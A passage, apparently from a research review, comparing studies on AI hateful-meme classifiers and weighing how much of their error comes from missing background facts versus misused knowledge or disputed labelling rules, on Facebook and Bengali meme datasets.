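| Automatic and corrected graphs in MemeGraphs | The quality of the facts and descriptions | Whether this classifier benefits from better ones |
| De Giorgis and colleagues | The type of question | Little, because a model chose the facts |
| *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes*, with and without reasoning | The chance to use existing information | Little, because it adds no facts |
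| *ExPO-HM* with and without the policy manual | The description of the labelling rule | Little, because it adds no facts about memes |
| Chen and colleagues, before and after rewriting | How obvious the harm is | Little, because a failure could have several causes |

KID provides the best evidence that missing facts matter. Adding facts supplied by Gemini removed about 20 of 166 errors on Hateful Memes, or 12 percent. This figure could overstate the role of knowledge, because Gemini's text sometimes explains the joke or hints at whether the meme is hateful. It could also be too low, because nobody checked whether Gemini had supplied the right facts.

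On abusive Bengali memes, the same method removed about 59 percent of the errors, although Gemini's assessment may account for much of the improvement. The share of errors from missing knowledge depends on the model and the memes, so a figure from one collection may not apply to others.

The evidence that errors have causes besides missing knowledge is stronger on the Facebook memes. ExPO-HM gained six points without retrieved facts, and GPT-4.1 did worse than a smaller model that had learned the dataset's rule. KID's facts also helped much less when listed at the end of the description than when placed beside the things they explained. If the model lacked only facts, their position should have mattered less.

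However, an improvement without retrieved text doesn't prove that the model had every fact it needed, because training on labelled memes can teach it new references, as the "vegetable" example shows. The Facebook collection also dates from 2020 and uses stock photographs, so it probably contains fewer obscure or recent references than the memes a platform receives today, which would make missing knowledge look less important.

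On the Facebook memes, failure to use knowledge the model already has and disagreement over the rule for what counts as hateful probably cause more errors than missing facts. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion for Bengali memes or for references newer than the model.

Researchers could run much of the proposed test with the background that Park and colleagues collected for the Facebook memes. They would have to remove any verdicts from it and write the interpretations, but they could use another meme's background as the irrelevant text.
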